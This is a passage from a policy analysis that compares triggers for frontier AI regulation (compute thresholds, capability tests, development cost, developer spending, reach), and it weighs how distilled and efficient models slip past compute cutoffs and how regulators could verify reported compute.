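Benchmarks saturate when the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. This is a serious problem for a rule that compares models with the most advanced ones, because the best model and the tenth best score about the same on a saturated test. Several of the benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested in 2025 are now too easy to separate the leading models, so a combined score would need new benchmarks every year or so.

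A fixed pass mark is less vulnerable because the clause only has to separate models that can take control of 32 of the 100 test networks from those that can't. It doesn't matter if the strongest models take control of all 100. The number of covered models would grow as the ability spread. The agency might eventually make the test networks harder if it judged that better defences had reduced the danger, but it wouldn't need to do so to keep the test working.

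Leaked questions are a bigger threat to a fixed score threshold, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too high. The trigger then covers harmless models, though replacing a quarter of the networks each year limits this.

### The cost of finding out

If only a test can show that a model is exempt, every small developer may have to pay for one. The cost depends on the kind of test. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led research project, ran nine models through nine benchmarks of practical tasks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and the project's software cut the time needed from weeks to hours. In the worked clause, the computing for one full test would cost $5,000.

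Expert labour costs more. To compare models with people on AI research tasks, the evaluator METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts for its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, those 568 hours would cost about $57,000, not counting the staff who designed the tasks. An agency could reuse the results to assess later models, spreading the cost over many developers. A trial of whether a model helps novices needs new participants for each model, so its cost is harder to share.

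These sums are trivial for a company that can afford to train Model A. They would add a lot to the $670,000 cost of training B, and someone who fine-tunes a model for $100 could not pay them. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study that Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) edited for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) recommends testing in tiers. Only models that exceed a set capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would go on to the rigorous and expensive evaluations.

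The worked clause follows the same approach. Developers below 10^23 operations have no duties unless they are businesses offering a modified model, most others run a free automated test, and the agency pays for the few full tests. The agency could reduce the burden further by reviving SB 1047's comparison with models already known to be safe. It should limit the comparison to benchmarks that measure the dangerous ability, since a student model can be worse than a safe model at nearly everything yet better at breaking into networks.

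## Choosing between triggers a regulator can administer

A capability trigger can cover Model B and a compute threshold usually can't, but the threshold is much easier to apply. A drafter who has to choose between them can start from three tests that are already in law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to consider them when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions:

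- Can a developer find out, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law will cover it?
- Is it simple to find out?
- Can anyone other than the developer verify the answer?

These tests only measure how easy a rule is to administer. A law that covered every developer headquartered in San Francisco would pass all three but do little for safety. A regulator also has to ask how many capable models a trigger misses and how many harmless ones it catches.

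The same section limits what the department can recommend. Its definition of a frontier model must cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a description that fits an efficient leading model like C better than a student model that trails its teacher. The department must also follow any definition in federal law, to the extent that the definition fits the Act's purposes. If Congress adopts a compute figure, the department will probably have to recommend the same one.

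### Five triggers compared

| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Capable models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | With records | Many | Few at 10^26, more at 10^25 |
| Capability | No | No | With access to the model | Fewest | Few |
| Development cost | Roughly | Mostly | With records | Many | Few at $100 million |
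| Developer's size or spending | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | All those from small developers | Many |
| Reach | No | Not for open models | Partly | Many | Many |

Development cost is close to compute measured in dollars, so a cost threshold misses the same models as a compute threshold. Cost is also harder to predict than compute because chip prices change. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that took more than $5 million of computing to develop if its developer's models had cost over $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. At the prices used earlier, Model A costs $107 million, Model C $33 million and Model B $670,000. The bill would cover A, and would cover C if its developer had spent enough on other models in those 12 months. It would not cover B unless the developer had to include the cost of A's text.

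Reach, measured in users or downloads, is a sensible trigger for harms that grow with use, such as a fault in a model that millions of people rely on. It works badly for weapons, where one user is enough to cause the harm. A company that keeps Model A in house has no outside users to count, and nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release. Regulators may never know the number for an open model, because people can copy the weights from each other.

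### The argument for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most careful case for compute. They rate eleven possible measures, including capability tests and user numbers but not development cost or developer size. Compute is the only one they rate high on all four of ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, verifiability and correlation with cost. Developers can also estimate it before training. They rate its correlation with risk as only medium, below that of capability tests.

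They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions. The test results should then decide which further safeguards the law requires, and the developer should be able to drop unnecessary precautions. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

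SB 53 fits this principle fairly well because it mostly requires disclosure. SB 1047 fit less well because it would have required every developer above its cutoffs to be able to shut a model down, regardless of test results.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. That is a good argument for having some filter, but it doesn't show that the filter must be set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If the first test is free and automatic, as in the clause on cyberattacks above, a regulator can set the filter far lower.

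### Does cutting compute also cut ability?

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute will get a weaker model. The 2020 scaling study supports this claim under that condition.

Distillation violates the condition, because a developer with access to a good teacher model can change the training method at will. DeepSeek compared two versions of one model that used almost the same total compute. The version trained on R1's answers did far better in mathematics than the one trained without a teacher. With a gain that large, a developer can use much less compute and still have a capable model.

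A weaker form of the claim holds. Distilled models rarely outperform the models they learn from, so a company can't use distillation alone to reach a new level of ability below the compute cutoff. Somebody has to train a model like A first. If the law covers A, its developer has already had to assess what A can do. But nobody has had to check whether the distilled model, B, kept A's safeguards, or what a small company plans to do with B.

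For efficient models, Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are natural progress and not evasion. That may well be true of Model C's developer, but whatever the developer's motives, C is equally capable and is exempt under a cutoff of 10^26. Heim and Koessler also expected this progress to be gradual, and doubted that improvements after pretraining would let a model match others with orders of magnitude more compute. But in the comparison of open models above, R1's 32-billion-parameter student beat Llama 3.1 405B on science questions with less than a tenth of the compute, although it could write longer answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release.

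Heim and Koessler's advice that laws should count only pretraining compute is outdated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute. Counting only pretraining would be simpler, but it would ignore the reasoning training that now accounts for much of a leading model's ability.

A cutoff also gives developers a reason to stay under it, and *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) warns that companies may deliberately optimise their models to do so. It would be hard to prove that a company had this motive, because using less compute also saves money.

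### What the California Report recommends

Governor Newsom appointed an expert group after vetoing SB 1047. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), considers four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from another field.

| Threshold based on | Example from another field | Assessment for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Firms with up to 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping records of injuries at work | Generally undesirable |
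| Cost, including training compute | Factories need a permit if they could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Compute may be the best of these, but not on its own |
| The model, such as its test results | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but people disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact, such as the number of users | The EU has stricter rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not have the data |

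The group's default advice is to choose the threshold that matches the law's purpose. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups should exempt small businesses, and one who wants to prevent misuse of a particular ability should test for that ability. By that standard, a law against catastrophic misuse should use a capability trigger, and a compute trigger would need a practical justification. Much like Heim and Koessler, the group justifies compute as an inexpensive initial screen. It lists distillation and synthetic data among the reasons compute is becoming harder to count.

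The two studies disagree about what outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler rate compute above capability tests because a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can rerun a capability test but may need to monitor a developer's chips to check its compute. Each study is right about a different kind of outsider. A university researcher can test Model B once it is public but can't see the chips that trained it, while a cloud company can measure its customers' computing but can't test their unreleased models. Neither can check a model that its developer trained on its own chips and never released.

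The group also warns against letting developers decide whether a law applies to them. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, many companies decided they were not covered. SB 53 also leaves that decision to the developer.

It argues that developer thresholds catch the wrong companies. They could miss DeepSeek, a small company that built an influential model, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which were also small by number of employees. They would cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering such manufacturers by applying its revenue test only to developers who have already exceeded the compute threshold.

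### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting only AI spending addresses the California group's complaint about manufacturers and companies with few employees, but this test would still not cover small developers of capable models.

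They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because the drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight by managing its business badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company likewise changes its models all the time, and some of its risks don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or dozens of small models might together do a task that none could do alone.

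This approach avoids several puzzles from earlier sections. If one company makes both A and B, it has to manage the risks of both, so the regulator doesn't have to decide whether B is a new model or a version of A, or count A's text towards B's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case for compute thresholds, in which a covered model invents a more efficient training method and the company uses it to train a model below the cutoff. If Model A had invented the method behind Model C, a regulator using a compute rule would have to decide whether to count any of A's compute towards C's total, which a spending rule makes unnecessary.

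Another objection to capability triggers is that if a law applies only once a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem for a law that relies on companies' own tests, but a mandatory screening test that follows the regulator's rules largely removes it.

A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies spend this much that the split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for a company the size of OpenAI.

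They admit the approach's main weakness. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Model B, from a small firm, is such a case. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. A company could appeal the organisation's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

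### Who can verify reported compute today

No government has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on what companies tell them. Regulators also can't independently confirm that a developer has disclosed every training run or that it hasn't used distillation to get around a threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while government bodies verify what they say. That verification can cover only companies that make disclosures.

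The best current check is a cloud company's billing records, which show what chips a customer rented and for how long. The regulator then has to estimate how efficiently the customer used them. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 2×10^15 operations per second and developers achieve between 30% and 50% of it. Model A's 53 million chip-hours would then amount to between 1.2×10^26 and 1.9×10^26 operations, which is above the American cutoff, while Model C's 17 million would amount to between 3.6×10^25 and 6×10^25, which is below it. The regulator would need the developer's own records only for a run of between about 28 and 46 million chip-hours.

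Requiring data centres to identify customers who use enough computing to train a covered model works only if the developer rents all its chips from one company. Many of the largest developers own their chips. Others might avoid the rule by dividing their training among three or four data centres, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains. This was technically difficult when the post appeared in 2024, but nearly every large developer had reasons to make it work.

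Billing records are even less informative about distillation. They could show that Model B's developer rented about 330,000 chip-hours, but not that it trained B on A's answers. If the developer paid for access to A, the compute used to generate those answers is on another company's bill, combined with the compute used to serve A's other customers. A rule that counts upstream compute is therefore harder to verify than one that counts only the compute used to train the student model.

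Better tools exist, but regulators can't rely on them yet. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of experiments it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counter for debugging, and it would be easy to tamper with. A secure meter for every chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough.

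A company's finances are easier to check, because large companies already have audited accounts. A regulator can find the revenue of a listed company such as Meta in its published results. Spending on AI research is harder to identify, especially at a company like Google that does many other things, so a law with a spending test has to define which spending counts.

Capability tests need no access to chips, but outsiders can check a classification only if they know the rules. They can't check classifications under the federal scheme based on cyber capabilities, because its framework is secret. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers face the burdens of a capability trigger but cannot predict when it will apply.

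### Four ways to combine triggers

Since no single trigger passes all five tests, most serious proposals use more than one.

Under Heim and Koessler's approach, developers have to test every model above 10^25 operations, and full duties apply only to models that prove dangerous in testing.

A law can set a lower compute cutoff for large developers. Full duties then apply to every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if its developer also has large AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic's proposed framework works this way.

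Under a compute-or-capability trigger, full duties apply to any model that either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or reaches a set score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must run a free screening test to find out whether their models need the full test.

Under a two-tier design, anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^23 operations only has to register it, state its compute, name any teacher model used to train it, and report serious incidents. Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research must meet the full duties for all their models.

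The table assumes that A, B and C would all pass the hacking test described earlier, and that the large companies meet both spending tests. The last column shows how each combination applies to a harmless model from a large company.

| Combination | A, from a large company | B, from A's maker | B, from a small firm | C, from a large company | Harmless model with C's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
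| Compute first, evaluation second | Full duties | None | None | Full duties | Test only |
| Lower cutoff for large developers | Full duties | None | None | Full duties | Full duties |
| Compute or capability | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Screening only |
| Light duties for all, heavy for a few | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The first two combinations give the same results for all three models but lead to different mistakes in other cases. Testing first exempts the harmless model, while the company-size test exempts a small start-up that trains a large model. Neither covers B, whose total is at most 9.2×10^24 operations if its developer used all of A's text. Anthropic's version would at least require a covered company to discuss B in its regular risk reports.

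Heim and Koessler's approach could also cover B if the filter were lower. With a filter of 10^24 operations, B's own training run would be enough to require a test, whichever model was its teacher. A run of that size costs about $560,000 at the prices used earlier, so university projects would rarely have to take the test, but many start-ups would.

A rule based on compute or capability is the only one of the four that gives a small firm's version of B full duties. The EU already has something like it, since the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25 operations, but the Commission has to notice the model first. Transformer calls such wording "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because AI changes too fast for a perfect definition. The rule depends on a good screening test and a duty to run it. Without that duty, a small developer would have no reason to find out that its model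 had reached the pass mark.

The last combination is the easiest to administer. A regulator can tell from a company's accounts whether it has the heavy duties, and a developer needs only a rough compute estimate to know whether it has the light ones. The combination formally treats the large company's harmless model as strictly as Model A, but one risk report can cover many minor models in a few lines. California may move towards broader basic duties. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026), and the state's November report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies.

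A drafter can improve the last combination by adding the screening test to the light duties. A small firm that trained B would then register it, run the test, and take on full duties if B reached the pass mark in the full evaluation. Most small developers would need only the screening test. This version is worse than a compute threshold on early determination, because a few developers would learn only after training that they had full duties. But they would know from the start that they had to run the test, and they could guess the result from the teacher's score.

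### The small firm that releases open weights

The hardest case is a firm with a handful of employees that distils model B from model A and publishes the weights. Only a capability trigger would cover it. The firm has little revenue and spends about $670,000 on training, and it may have no users of its own because people run B on their own computers.

Even a capability trigger works only if the law requires the test before release. Once the weights are public, a regulator can fine the firm but can't recall the copies, and anyone can remove B's safeguards with more training. A site that hosts open models could help by asking for a registration number before it publishes a large one. A firm abroad could still publish elsewhere, so this check would stop careless developers more reliably than determined ones.

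Covering such firms would cost less than critics suggest if the law applied only to newly trained models. Suppose 500 new models a year pass 10^23 operations, and registering and screening each one takes 16 hours of work at $100 an hour. Developers would then spend a total of $800,000 a year. If one model in twenty reached the screening score, the agency would run 25 full tests a year. At $5,000 each, the computing would cost $125,000. The agency would also need expert staff, who would probably cost more than the computing.

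Including modified models would cost far more, because there are tens of thousands of them online. If 20,000 needed the same 16 hours, the annual cost would be $32 million, paid mostly by people who had made a small change to a harmless model. A law could limit the cost by requiring a new screening test only when the original model came close to the screening score, or when the modification added training in a listed field such as hacking.

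Some small developers would also stop publishing weights rather than risk full duties, leaving researchers with fewer open models to study. The full duties would have to suit a five-person company, which can write a risk assessment for one model but can't run a large laboratory's safety programme.

An easier but partial measure would put more responsibility on A's developer. The law could require it to assess what a student model could learn from A's answers, and to watch for customers who collect them in bulk. This would make B harder to build from a closed teacher, but it would not help with a teacher like R1, which anyone can download and run in private.

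If models like B become both dangerous and common, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules about who may own or use them would work for long without close international cooperation. They also worry about how such rules would affect personal liberty. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models. Hospitals and power companies would need that protection under any of the four combinations, because some developers will be outside the law's reach.
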